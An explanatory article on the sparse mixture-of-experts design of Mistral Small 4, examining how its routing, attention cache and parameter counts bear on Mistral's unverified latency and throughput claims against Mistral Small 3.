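# The sparse mixture-of-experts design of Mistral Small 4 and its speed claims

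## What Mistral Small 4 is and how a mixture-of-experts model works

Mistral Small 4 is a large language model that the French company Mistral AI released on 16 March 2026. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are often only parts of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Mistral published the parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and measure its speed.

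Small 4 has 119 billion parameters and uses about 6 billion of them for each token. Mistral claims that it finishes a request in 40% less time than Mistral Small 3, an older model with 24 billion parameters, and that in a different setup it handles three times as many requests per second. The design and the way a server runs it explain how a model five times the size could be faster.

### The model and its predecessors

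Before Small 4, Mistral had separate lines of models for different jobs. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) lists three whose abilities the new model combines: Magistral for step-by-step reasoning, Pixtral for images, and Devstral for coding agents, which work through a programming task over many steps. Small 4 also takes over ordinary chat from the older Small models. It accepts text and images and writes text. Its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is 256K tokens, or exactly 262,144 according to NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026).

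The reasoning_effort setting lets users choose how much the model reasons. At "none" it replies directly, in the chat style of Small 3.2. At "high" it first writes out its reasoning, at about the same length as the Magistral models did. Each token of that reasoning takes time to generate, so the same question can take far longer at "high" than at "none" on identical hardware.

Three models with 24 billion parameters came before Mistral Small 4. The first, Small 3, appeared on 30 January 2025. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3* (2025) described it as "latency-optimized", with far fewer layers than competing models to shorten each pass through the network. The older model in Mistral's comparison was therefore already built for quick answers. Small 3.1 followed on 17 March 2025 and, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3.1* (2025), added image input and extended the context window from 32K tokens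 to up to 128K. Small 3.2 was released on 20 June 2025. VentureBeat's *Mistral just updated its open source Small model from 3.1 to 3.2* reported that it followed instructions better and produced fewer endless repetitions, with the architecture unchanged.

All three are dense models, meaning that they use every parameter for every token. Small 4 returns to the mixture-of-experts design that the Small line started with. According to a February 2024 entry in Mistral AI's *Changelog*, the name "mistral-small" first pointed to Mixtral 8x7B, an earlier mixture-of-experts model.

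Mistral AI's changelog listed no successor to Small 4 as of the 22 October 2026 entry, and Small 4 is the only Small model in the company's *Models Overview* that has not been deprecated or retired. The newer Mistral Large 4, announced in *Introducing Mistral Large 4* on 6 October 2026, belongs to a different line and is far bigger, with a trillion parameters.

### How a mixture of experts replaces part of a layer

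Small 4 is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and sends that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts.

The first part of each layer is attention, which lets a token's vector take in information from the tokens before it. In "Maria put the cake in the oven and then forgot about it", attention is how information about the cake reaches the vector for "it". The second part is a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a large table of parameters, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another table to restore the original length. The layer adds the output of each part to the vector and passes the result to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability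 for each possible next token.

The feed-forward networks usually hold most of a model's parameters. A dense model uses all of them for every token, so a network with twice the parameters needs about twice the computation. Adding parameters so that a dense model can store more knowledge therefore increases the computation for every token.

A mixture of experts loosens that tie. In place of one feed-forward network, the layer holds many smaller ones, the experts, and a router decides which of them will process the token at hand. The router is itself a small table of parameters with one row per expert. It multiplies the token's vector x by row i to get a score sᵢ, keeps the k experts with the highest scores, and turns those scores into weights that add up to 1:

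gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ) over the chosen experts j)

The chosen experts each process x, and the layer adds up their outputs after multiplying each by its weight:

y = sum of gᵢ · Eᵢ(x) over the chosen experts i

The model does not run experts outside the top k. Those two lines are the core of the design, though some versions compute the weights with a different function and some add a shared expert that processes every token.

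A toy layer shows the steps. Its vectors have two numbers, and its router picks two of four experts. The token's vector is (1, 2). The router's rows are (0, 1) for expert A, (1, −0.5) for B, (1, 0) for C and (−1, 0) for D. Expert A's score is 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2, and the same calculation gives the other scores.

| Expert | Score | Chosen | Weight | Expert's output | Weighted output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
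| A | 2 | yes | 0.73 | (3, −1) | (2.19, −0.73) |
| B | 0 | no | – | – | – |
| C | 1 | yes | 0.27 | (1, 5) | (0.27, 1.34) |
| D | −1 | no | – | – | – |

The weights are exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, each divided by their sum, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. The outputs of A and C are made up for illustration. The layer's result is the sum of the last column, about (2.46, 0.61). If each expert has 100 parameters, the layer stores 400 and uses 200 of them in this example.

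Small 4 works the same way, but its router picks 4 of 128 experts. That allows about 10.7 million different sets of experts in a single layer, compared with six in the toy layer. Mistral AI calls the design "granular" on its download page, *Mistral Small 4*, and the word fits because there are many small experts.

Developers train the router and the experts together. They don't assign each expert a subject, such as chemistry or French, as the name "expert" might suggest. The router selects experts separately for each token in each layer, so a single sentence passes through many combinations of experts. Developers also usually train the router to spread tokens fairly evenly, because experts that are rarely selected get little training.

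### Why every expert has to be in memory

Only a few experts work on each token, but a machine can't hold just those few, because other tokens need different ones. In the toy layer, a second token with the vector (2, −1) gets scores of −1, 2.5, 2 and −2, so the router picks B and C. A third token with the vector (−2, 0) goes to D and A, so the three tokens together have used all four experts.

The server also can't determine in advance which experts the router will choose, because the router's scores depend on a vector that doesn't exist until the layers below have finished. The layer then needs its experts immediately. Copying them from the computer's main memory to the graphics processor (GPU) that does the arithmetic is typically tens of times slower than reading them from the GPU's own memory, so a server built for speed keeps every expert in GPU memory. Some people accept slower answers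 in exchange for cheaper hardware, and either copy experts from main memory as needed or run some of them on the computer's ordinary processor.

Small 4 has about a quarter as many active parameters as Small 3, so it does less arithmetic for each token. But it needs more memory, because memory use depends on the total number of parameters, which is five times as large.

### Prefill, decode and the key-value cache

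A model handles a request in two stages, and they strain the hardware in different ways.

In prefill, the model processes the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are known from the start, so the GPU can handle hundreds or thousands of them in one pass. It reads a block of parameters from memory once and applies it to many vectors, so this stage is generally limited by how fast the chip can calculate.

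During decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so a 400-token answer takes about 400 consecutive passes through all the layers. In every pass, the chip has to read the parameters it needs from memory again, and if it is serving a single user, it uses each parameter for only one multiplication and one addition. A data-centre GPU can do a few hundred such operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so most of its computing power sits idle. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can read from its memory, therefore limits the speed of decode.

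In an invented example, a chip that reads 1,000 gigabytes per second runs a dense model whose parameters fill 20 gigabytes. Each decode step needs at least 20 milliseconds, however fast the chip calculates, which limits the answer to 50 tokens per second. A mixture of experts that reads only 5 gigabytes per token needs at least 5 milliseconds on the same chip, even if it stores 100 gigabytes. This is the main reason to expect a sparse model to answer a lone user quickly.

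The chip has to read the key-value cache as well as the parameters. In each layer, attention compares the current token with all earlier ones, using two vectors per earlier token called the key and the value. The server stores these vectors in the cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Prefill fills the cache with entries for the prompt, and each decode step reads the cache and adds the entries for one more token.

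The cache grows with the length of the text, and every request has its own. If one token's entries take 100 kilobytes (again an invented figure), a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes 1 gigabyte, and a request that fills a 262,144-token window takes about 26 gigabytes. The cache has to fit in the memory left over after the parameters are loaded. A mixture of experts doesn't make the cache smaller, because it changes the feed-forward part of the layer and not the attention, so designers who want a smaller cache have to change the attention.

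### Latency against throughput

Decoding for one user leaves the chip mostly idle, so servers process several requests together. The number of requests in one step is the batch size. The chip reads a block of parameters once and applies it to one vector from each request, so a step for sixteen users takes much less than sixteen times as long as a step for one.

Each step does take longer, though, because the chip has to read sixteen caches and do sixteen times the arithmetic. The example below runs a dense model on the same imaginary chip, with plausible step times filled in by hand and prefill left out.

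| Batch size | Time per step | Time for a 400-token answer | Requests completed per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 ms | 8 s | 0.125 |
| 16 | 25 ms | 10 s | 1.6 |
| 64 | 50 ms | 20 s | 3.2 |

The third column shows end-to-end latency, the time one user waits from sending a request to receiving the last token. The last column shows throughput, the work the server completes per second across all users. Going from 1 request to 16 makes the wait only 25% longer and multiplies throughput by almost thirteen. Going from 16 to 64 doubles both throughput and the wait. The top of the table suits someone talking to a voice assistant, while the bottom suits a company summarising a million documents overnight, because no one is waiting for any single answer.

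Completion time is roughly the wait in the queue, plus prefill, plus the number of answer tokens multiplied by the time per step. If a server always has N requests in progress and each takes T seconds, it completes N / T requests per second. A newer model could therefore triple the requests per second by finishing each one in a third of the time, by fitting three times as many into memory at once, or by a combination of the two. Shorter answers would reduce completion time and increase requests per second, even if the hardware were no faster.

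Operators set the balance with a few limits. *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, Mistral AI's information page for the model, suggests a launch command for vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. The command limits each batch to 128 requests and each step to 16,384 tokens. A prompt that filled the whole context window would need sixteen prefill steps, which may slow down other users' answers.

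Batching also removes much of a mixture of experts' saving in memory reads. With one user, a decode step reads only the few experts that the router picked. With many users, different tokens go to different experts, as the three tokens did in the toy layer, and the chip ends up reading most of the experts in every step. Small 4 then has to read close to its full 119 billion parameters per step, while Small 3, a dense model, reads 24 billion at any batch size. The saving in arithmetic remains, because each token still passes through only four of the experts that the router can choose from. This saving matters most when the batch is large enough, or the prompts long enough, for calculation to become the limit.

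The sparse model's advantage over the dense one can thus be large for a single user, shrink or reverse at moderate batch sizes, and return at very large ones. The batch sizes at which these changes happen depend on the chip, the number format and the length of the text. Mistral's two claims come from different setups, one tuned for latency and one for throughput, so a buyer cannot assume a single server will deliver both gains at once.

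## What Mistral said about speed and what it left out

Mistral AI's announcement of 16 March 2026 gives both speed claims as bullet points: a "40% reduction in end-to-end completion time (latency-optimized setup)" and "3x more requests per second (throughput-optimized setup) compared to Mistral Small 3". Only the second includes a comparison with the older model, so read strictly, the 40% has no baseline. On the model's information page, Mistral AI puts both figures into one sentence that ends with "compared to Mistral Small 3", and most readers will apply those words to both. Mistral AI very likely meant that, since a reduction needs a baseline and the company mentions no other.

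Mistral doesn't define either setup or state that one server achieves both gains. With the same number of requests in progress, finishing each in 60% of the time would multiply requests per second by only 1.67. A server achieving both gains would therefore also need 1.8 times as many requests in progress as a server running Small 3.

### Converting the figures

Suppose Small 3 takes 10 seconds to complete a request. With a 40% cut in completion time, Small 4 takes 6 seconds, which makes it 10 / 6 ≈ 1.67 times as fast. The Decoder's *Mistral's new Small 4 model punches above its weight* reported the claim as "40 percent faster". Taken literally, that means 1.4 times the speed, so the request would take 10 / 1.4 ≈ 7.1 seconds, a 29% cut.

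Mistral used the same shorthand, so it's hard to blame the outlet. TestingCatalog's *Mistral releases Mistral Small 4 model under Apache 2.0 licence* reproduces a release-day post from the company's developer account on X, with the words "40% faster, 3x more throughput". This wording makes a weaker case than Mistral's longer version does.

The post also replaces "requests per second" with "throughput", which many engineers measure in tokens per second. The two measures give the same ratio only if both models generate answers of the same length. Ignoring prefill, a server that generates 4,000 tokens per second completes 10 requests per second if each answer has 400 tokens, and 20 if each has 200. "3x more" could literally mean four times as many, but TestingCatalog took it to mean triple, which is almost certainly right.

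### The missing test conditions

Checking these numbers requires running both models the way Mistral did, but Mistral hasn't published how it ran its tests. The announcement and the information page give only the two ratios, without absolute figures, so a user who measures Small 4 at 12 requests per second can't tell whether that agrees with Mistral's result.

The second claim, that Small 4 handles three times as many requests per second as Small 3, could mean something very different depending on how many GPUs each model used. The launch command on Mistral AI's information page splits each layer of Small 4 across two GPUs. Small 3 needs much less hardware. Mistral AI wrote in January 2025 that a compressed version runs on a single RTX 4090, a gaming card. If Mistral tested Small 4 on two GPUs and Small 3 on one, Small 4 would handle only 1.5 times as many requests per GPU. If it tested Small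 4 on four GPUs and Small 3 on one, that figure would fall to 0.75, and a company could handle more requests by running four copies of Small 3 on the same four GPUs. A fair test would give both models the same hardware and run as many copies of Small 3 as fit on it. Mistral may well have done that, but it hasn't said so.

The number format may also account for part of the speed gain. Small 4 is available in FP8, which stores a parameter in about 8 bits, and in NVFP4, which uses about 4 bits, roughly halving the bytes the chip has to read. In its download notes, Mistral AI recommends FP8 for accuracy and NVFP4 for throughput, and warns users of the 4-bit version to expect "lower performance on long context". If the test compared a 4-bit Small 4 with an 8-bit or 16-bit Small 3, part of the gain came from the smaller format, and Small 3 users could get some of it by compressing the model they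 already have. The launch commands don't help to identify the format tested, because the NVFP4 command in Mistral AI's *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603-NVFP4* has the same two-GPU split and batch limits as the FP8 command.

Speculative decoding could matter even more for the first claim. In this technique, a small helper model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one step and keeps the ones that pass. Mistral trained such a helper for Small 4. The launch command in Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B Eagle* sets it to three guesses per step, so each step yields between one and four tokens. If decode took up nearly all of the completion time and guessing added no time, an average of 1.67 tokens per step would produce the whole 40% cut. Mistral repeats both speed claims on the helper's page but doesn't state whether it used the helper in the tests.

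One small clue suggests that the claimed speed gains exclude speculative decoding. In the copy of Mistral AI's information page on NVIDIA's documentation site, speculative decoding comes right after the speed claims, as a way to "further improve efficiency". "Further" presumably means that it would add to the claimed gains, but one word is weak evidence.

Even the baseline is uncertain, because "Mistral Small 3" could mean version 3, 3.1 or 3.2. Mistral AI writes "Mistral Small 3.2" in full elsewhere in the announcement, which suggests that the plain name means the original model from January 2025. But 3.2 was the only version Mistral still offered through its own service in March 2026. According to ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, which tracks the company's documentation, the first two versions retired on 30 November 2025 and 3.2 on 31 July 2026. Mistral published the parameters of all three, so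 the retirements don't rule out a new test of the older versions. The choice of version probably has little effect on the time per token, since all three are dense models with 24 billion parameters, but it could affect the number of tokens, because 3.2 is less prone to endless repetition. Fixing the answer length would avoid this difference, but Mistral doesn't say whether it did so.

It also doesn't give the length of the prompts, which determines how much of the completion time is prefill. It doesn't state the reasoning setting either, though a comparison with Small 3 makes most sense with reasoning off. The serving software is also unknown. Mistral AI worked with NVIDIA to optimise the open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang for the new model. If Small 3's figures came from an older release of the same program, the comparison also includes the software improvements made in between.

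SGLang's guide to running Mistral Small 4 repeats both claims and describes two speed tests. One sends ten prompts, one at a time, and the other sends a thousand, with up to 100 in progress at once. Both use prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 512. In May 2026 the results were still marked "TODO". Running the tests on both Small 4 and Small 3 would give ratios to compare with Mistral's, but a mismatch would be hard to interpret without knowing Mistral's test conditions.

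### How Mistral reported the speed of Small 3

Mistral had been almost as brief about the older model, Small 3. In January 2025 it advertised "150 tokens/s latency" (a rate, not a latency) and called Small 3 more than three times faster than Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model from Meta, "on the same hardware". It didn't name the hardware. The Small 4 announcement doesn't even say that the hardware was the same.

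The launch chart, reproduced in The Decoder's *New Mistral Small 3 does more with less under Apache license*, plots four models' scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro against their latency. One of them is GPT-4o mini, a closed model that outsiders can reach only as a hosted service, so at least one point on the chart must come from hardware that Mistral didn't control. In March 2025 Mistral AI again gave a speed of 150 tokens per second, this time for Small 3.1, and again didn't state the conditions.

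A rough calculation shows why the unspecified setup matters. At one byte per parameter, writing a single answer at 150 tokens per second means reading 24 gigabytes for each token, or 3,600 gigabytes per second. The H100, NVIDIA's widely used data-centre GPU, reads at most about 3,350 gigabytes per second. If the 150 refers to one user's answer, Mistral must have used several GPUs, a faster GPU, a more compact number format or speculative decoding. Each of these would give a different baseline for Small 4.

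The 40% refers to the whole completion time, including prefill, and Mistral hasn't said that the two tests had the same setup. Multiplying 150 by 1.67 to get 250 tokens per second is therefore not a reliable way to estimate Small 4's speed.

### A documented test: Mellum 2

*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes its speed test properly in a single paragraph. Mellum 2 is a mixture-of-experts model for programming from the software company JetBrains. It has 12 billion parameters and uses 2.5 billion per token, and its router picks 8 of 64 experts. The team compared its speed with that of two dense models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and took the prompt and answer lengths from real code-completion work.

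| Condition | Kojic and colleagues | Mistral AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older or rival model | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | "Mistral Small 3", version not given |
| Hardware | One H100 with 80 GB | Not given |
| Number format | FP8 | Not given |
| Software | vLLM | Not given |
| Prompt and answer length | 2,304 and 256 tokens on average | Not given |
| Load | One request at a time, then a saturated server | "Latency-optimized" and "throughput-optimized" |
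| Speculative decoding | Apparently off | Not given |
| Form of the results | Tokens and requests per second | Ratios only |

With one request at a time, Mellum 2 generated 192 tokens per second and Qwen2.5-7B generated 193. On a saturated server, Mellum 2 completed 20.2 requests per second, Qwen2.5-7B 16.7 and Qwen3-8B 11.3. Mellum 2's figures are consistent, since 20.2 answers of 256 tokens each second come to about 5,170 tokens per second, and the team reports 5,179. The description doesn't give the number of simultaneous requests on the saturated server. The table's entry "apparently off" is based on a remark elsewhere in the report that the team removes the model's built-in guessing component for inference.

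Mellum 2 uses about a third as many parameters per token as Qwen2.5-7B but was no faster for a single user. JetBrains had set out to build the best model it could at Qwen2.5-7B's speed, so the equal speeds don't show that sparsity had no benefit. They do show that active parameter count alone is not a reliable guide to a model's speed. One of the team's design trials also showed this, since a model with 2 active experts had only about 1.5 times lower latency than one with 8.

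Mellum 2's 21% lead over Qwen2.5-7B on the saturated server isn't due only to the experts either, because the model also saves time by limiting attention to the latest 1,024 tokens in three of every four layers. Kojic and colleagues found that the number of key-value heads, which determines how much the model caches for each token, had the biggest influence on throughput under heavy load. Small 4 also differs from Small 3 in its attention, so even a well-documented threefold gain would not show how much the experts contributed.

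A gain of 21% is far from a tripling, but it isn't evidence against Mistral, because Small 4 uses about 5% of its parameters for each token, Mellum 2 uses about 21%, and the two were compared with different dense models. Anyone with one H100 can rerun the JetBrains test and check the result. But for Small 4, calculation can show only whether gains of the claimed size are possible, not what Mistral measured.

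### Shorter answers are a separate claim

Mistral AI also argues that Small 4 saves time by giving shorter answers. Its evidence is a chart of scores and average answer lengths on three benchmarks, with reasoning on. On AA LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, Small 4 scored 0.72 with 1.6K characters per answer, while Qwen models used 5.8K to 6.1K for comparable scores. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it beat OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B with 20% less output.

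Shorter answers can save a lot of time. At about four characters per token, 1.6K characters is about 400 tokens and 6K is about 1,500. If two models took the same time per token, the one with the shorter answers would spend over 70% less time on decode, which is more than the 40% in the headline claim. Cutting output by 20% would make decode 1.25 times as fast per answer. It wouldn't shorten prefill, which can be a large part of the wait on a test with long documents.

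The time saved by shorter answers doesn't come from sparsity. The number of experts affects how long a model takes to produce each token, but the number of tokens in an answer depends mostly on the model's training and the reasoning setting. A dense model whose answers were shorter by the same proportion would save the same share of its decode time. GPT-OSS 120B is also a mixture of experts, of about the same size as Small 4, so the use of experts can't explain the 20% difference on LiveCodeBench. The chart compares Small 4 with other companies' models, so it doesn't show how the length of its answers compares with Small 3's.

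The chart's use of characters is also awkward, because different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. It's unclear from the caption whether the count includes the written-out reasoning, which can be much longer than the final answer. If not, the chart is a poor guide to waiting time.

Short answers are an advantage only if they are as good as long ones, and another figure gives some reason for caution. Design for Online's *Mistral*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists 44.7% for Small 4 on long-context reasoning and credits its data to Artificial Analysis and Hugging Face. That is far below Mistral's 0.72, but the page doesn't give the reasoning setting, so the two scores may come from different modes of the model.

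Answer length could also have affected the headline claims. If Mistral let each model stop when it had finished, and Small 4 wrote 240 tokens where Small 3 wrote 400, decode time would fall by 40% with no change in the time per token. A difference that large is unlikely with reasoning off, because Small 4 shares its chat style with Small 3.2. Publishing the average answer length for both models would show whether length affected the results.

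## What the published configuration shows about the architecture

A language model's parameters come with a configuration, a short list of settings such as the number of layers and the size of each table. Serving software needs the configuration to build the model, so a mistake in one of the main sizes would usually stop the model from loading. Small 4's settings are enough to recalculate its total of 119 billion parameters, test Mistral's figures for active parameters, and calculate how much memory each token of a conversation takes.

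The fullest list of configuration values is in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.mistral4.configuration*, the documentation for training software. These values are defaults, so they apply only where the model's own configuration file doesn't set something else. Other sources support most of them. Vultr's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, a cloud provider's page, gives the same layer count, hidden size and attention head count. A user's forum post, *Running Mistral Small 4 119B NVFP4 on NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10)* (2026), gives the same attention sizes. If the experts had a different size, the parameter total would be wrong by billions.

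| Setting | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Layers | 36 |
| Hidden size (length of a token's vector) | 4,096 |
| Vocabulary (number of different tokens) | 131,072 |
| Attention heads per layer | 32 |
| Stored attention values per token and layer | 256 + 64 |
| Routed experts per layer | 128 |
| Routed experts chosen per token | 4 |
| Shared experts per layer | 1 |
| Inner size of an expert | 2,048 |

A token enters the model as a number between 0 and 131,071. The embedding table has one row of 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the token's row. The vector in that row then goes through the 36 layers, which all have the same shape.

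### Attention with a compressed cache

Attention runs in 32 heads, which compare the current token with earlier ones in parallel. Each head has its own query, a vector whose match with the keys of earlier tokens determines how much of each token's value the head uses. In the original form of attention, each head also has its own keys and values, so a model with 32 heads must cache 32 keys and 32 values for every token in every layer.

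Small 3 stores fewer keys and values by sharing them among query heads. The configuration file for a compressed copy of Small 3 on Hugging Face, a site for publishing models, lists 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so each group of four query heads uses the same keys and values. Each key and each value contains 128 numbers, so Small 3 stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 40 layers.

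Small 4 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the keys and values before storing them. Each attention layer multiplies a token's vector of 4,096 numbers by a matrix to produce 320 numbers, and the cache stores only these. The first 256 are the latent vector, a summary from which every head can derive its own key and value. The other 64 are the part of the key that encodes the token's position, which all 32 heads share.

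A head's full key has 128 numbers, 64 derived from the latent vector and 64 from the shared position part. Its value also has 128 numbers, all derived from the latent vector. Deriving them again for thousands of earlier tokens at every step would be slow, but a server can avoid that by changing the order of the multiplication. Let c be an earlier token's latent vector, K the table that turns it into one head's key, and q the matching part of that head's query. The score is

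q · (K c) = (Kᵀ q) · c

The server calculates Kᵀ q once per step and compares it directly with every stored c. For the values, it can similarly add up the latent vectors first and expand only the sum.

The position part is separate because of this trick. Small 4 marks positions by rotating part of each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. If the model rotated the whole key, a different rotation would come between q and K for every earlier token, and the server could no longer calculate Kᵀ q once for all of them.

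Saving memory this way requires some extra arithmetic, because each head now compares vectors of 320 numbers instead of 128. The unusual length also caused problems with some serving software in the first days after the release.

According to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method with its V2 model and found that it gave slightly better results than attention with separate keys and values for each head. Sharing keys and values between heads gave worse results. DeepSeek ran those tests on its own models. Mistral hasn't published a similar test for Small 4, so nobody outside Mistral can say whether the smaller cache affected the model's quality.

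NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.mistral4.model* describes a small change Mistral made to the method, an extra scaling of the query's position part that depends on how far into the text the token is and helps with long texts. vLLM's guide to serving the model, *mistralai/Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*, adds that the long context window comes from stretching a base length of 8K tokens by a factor of 128. That gives 1,048,576 positions, four times the 262,144 that Mistral recommends, so the 256K window is Mistral's choice and not a limit set by the size of any table.

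### How much memory each token takes

At 2 bytes (16 bits) per number, each token takes up 320 × 36 × 2 = 23,040 bytes of cache in Small 4. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of model designs, lists the same figure as 22.5 KiB (1 KiB is 1,024 bytes). Small 3 needs 2,048 × 40 × 2 = 163,840 bytes per token, about seven times as much.

| | Small 3 | Small 4 | Small 4, latent attention off |
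| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers per token and layer | 2,048 | 320 | 8,192 |
| Layers | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| Bytes per token at 16 bits | 163,840 | 23,040 | 589,824 |
| 10,000-token conversation | 1.6 GB | 0.23 GB | 5.9 GB |

The last column describes a fallback in which the server computes and stores every head's full key and value, or 32 × (128 + 128) = 8,192 numbers per layer. Small 4 then needs 3.6 times as much cache as Small 3, so its cache is smaller only if the software supports latent attention. With that support, a request that fills the 262,144-token window takes about 6 GB of cache.

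These figures can be checked against logs from two users who ran Small 4 on small desktop computers with NVIDIA's GB10 chip and 128 GB of memory. In *Running Mistral Small 4 (119B MoE) on DGX Spark with SGLang*, a user who signs as William posted the start-up log of a server with latent attention on. The server had reserved 19.55 GB of cache for 910,897 tokens. At 23,040 bytes per token, that many tokens would need 20.99 billion bytes, which is 19.55 GB if a gigabyte is counted as 1,073,741,824 bytes, as such programs often do.

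The user in *Running Mistral Small 4 119B NVFP4 on NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10)* had to switch latent attention off. The server then required 23.07 GB for a context of 42,000 tokens, which matches 42,000 × 589,824 bytes if a GB is 2^30 bytes. The user also reported needing about 36 GB at 65,536 tokens, and the same formula gives 36.0 GB.

The agreement matters because both servers read their sizes from Mistral's published files, not from NVIDIA's defaults. An error in the number of layers or the width of the latent vector would have changed the second or third digit.

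The numbers assume 16-bit storage. A server can also store the cache at 8 bits, which halves its size for both models and leaves the ratio at about seven. A dense model with latent attention could save just as much memory. Cache size matters particularly for Mistral's second claim, since a smaller cache leaves room for more requests at once.

### The router and the five experts

The router in each layer is a table of 128 rows with 4,096 numbers each. It converts all 128 scores into probabilities, keeps the four highest, and rescales them to add up to 1. This gives the same weights as applying the formula for gᵢ to the four chosen scores alone, because the rescaling cancels the contribution of the other 124.

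A basic feed-forward network has two tables, but each of Small 4's experts has three. Two of them, called "gate" and "up", each turn the 4,096 numbers into 2,048. The expert applies a smooth non-linear function to the gate's output and multiplies the two results number by number, so the gate can strengthen or suppress each of the 2,048 values. The third table, "down", turns the product back into 4,096 numbers:

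E(x) = W_down · (silu(W_gate x) × W_up x), where silu(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z))

An expert therefore has 3 × 4,096 × 2,048 = 25.2 million parameters.

Mistral's announcement mentions 128 experts with four active per token. It leaves out a fifth, the shared expert, which processes every token. NVIDIA's defaults include one, and vLLM also names it. The layer's output is then

y = S(x) + sum of gᵢ · Eᵢ(x) over the four chosen experts i

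where S is the shared expert. Designers add a shared expert so that the knowledge almost every token needs, such as basic grammar, sits in one place. Otherwise many of the routed experts would each have to learn it. In Small 4 it has the same size as the others, so each token gets a quarter more expert computation than "four active" suggests.

Small 4 has experts in all 36 layers. Some designs keep an ordinary feed-forward network in the first few layers, and NVIDIA's software has a setting for how many, which defaults to zero for this model.

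### Does the router choose within groups?

Two of NVIDIA's defaults would change the routing considerably by dividing the 128 experts into eight groups and restricting the router to one group per token.

*feat* (NanoCode012, 2026), a change that added Small 4 to the training program Axolotl, shows how such a selection works. The code adds up the two highest probabilities in each group and keeps the group or groups with the highest sums. It sets the probabilities in the other groups to zero and picks the four highest that remain. It skips the whole step unless the configuration sets more than one group.

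If the experts were split into eight groups of 16 and the router selected one group, a layer would have 8 × 1,820 = 14,560 possible sets of four experts. The 10.7 million sets mentioned earlier assume that the router can choose freely among all 128 experts.

The setting in Mistral's own file determines which of the two is right, because it can override NVIDIA's defaults. Those defaults may be left over from DeepSeek's software, since Small 4's software borrows much from it and a configuration on Hugging Face for a model of the DeepSeek-V3.2 type also lists eight groups. Grouping is most useful when a model's experts are spread over many machines, because it limits how many machines each token's data is sent to. Small 4 fits on one or two large GPUs, so it would gain little from grouping. This makes grouping less plausible for Small 4 but doesn't rule it out.

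Whether the router uses expert groups does not affect the parameter counts and has little effect on memory reads. If the router spreads tokens evenly, it picks each expert for one token in 32 with or without groups, so a batch of unrelated tokens uses the same number of different experts on average.

### Where the 119 billion parameters are

Adding up the tables gives the total.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
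| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 129 × 25.2 million × 36 layers | 116.87 billion |
| Attention | 28.0 million × 36 layers | 1.01 billion |
| Routers | 128 × 4,096 × 36 layers | 0.02 billion |
| Embedding table | 131,072 × 4,096 | 0.54 billion |
| Output table | 131,072 × 4,096 | 0.54 billion |
| All parts that process text | | 119.0 billion |

The 28.0 million attention parameters consist of 8.4 million for the queries, 2.9 million for compressing and expanding the keys and values, and 16.8 million for combining the output of the 32 heads. The output table turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. The tables for normalising vectors between steps add a negligible number of parameters.

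Mistral AI's information page lists 119.4 billion parameters, 0.4 billion more than the sum. Most of the difference is the image encoder, which converts pictures into vectors that the language model can process. Mistral developed this type of encoder for Pixtral, where it had about 400 million parameters. According to vLLM, the encoder cuts an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and accepts images of up to 1,540 by 1,540 pixels, or at most 12,100 squares.

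The close match also supports the settings used in the calculation. Without the shared expert, the total would be 0.9 billion parameters lower, and the image encoder would have to be three times as large to make up the difference. If even one layer had an ordinary feed-forward network of the size in NVIDIA's defaults, the total would be about 3 billion lower.

The same addition works for Small 3. Its configuration lists 40 layers with a hidden size of 5,120 and a feed-forward inner size of 32,768, which gives its feed-forward networks 20.1 billion parameters. Its attention has 2.1 billion and its two vocabulary tables have 1.3 billion. The total is 23.6 billion, which Mistral rounds to 24 billion.

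Small 4 has fewer layers than Small 3, shorter vectors, and half as many attention parameters, so it isn't a scaled-up Small 3. Nearly all of its extra size is in the experts, which hold 98% of its parameters. The five experts that process each token together act like a feed-forward network with an inner size of 10,240, less than a third of Small 3's.

### How many parameters a token uses

Mistral has published three figures for the number of active parameters. Its announcement gives 6 billion, or 8 billion "including embedding and output layers", while its information page gives 6.5 billion. The configuration also yields three counts, depending on how one treats the two vocabulary tables.

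| What the count includes | Active parameters |
| --- | --- |
| Five experts, attention and router in each layer | 5.56 billion |
| The same plus the output table | 6.10 billion |
| The same plus both vocabulary tables | 6.63 billion |

For questions about speed, the most useful figure is 6.10 billion, which includes the output table but not the embedding table. The model multiplies the final vector by the whole output table each time it generates a token, but it reads only the current token's row of the embedding table, which is 4,096 of 537 million numbers. For most tokens of a prompt, 5.56 billion is the better figure, because the next token is already known and the model doesn't need the output table to predict it.

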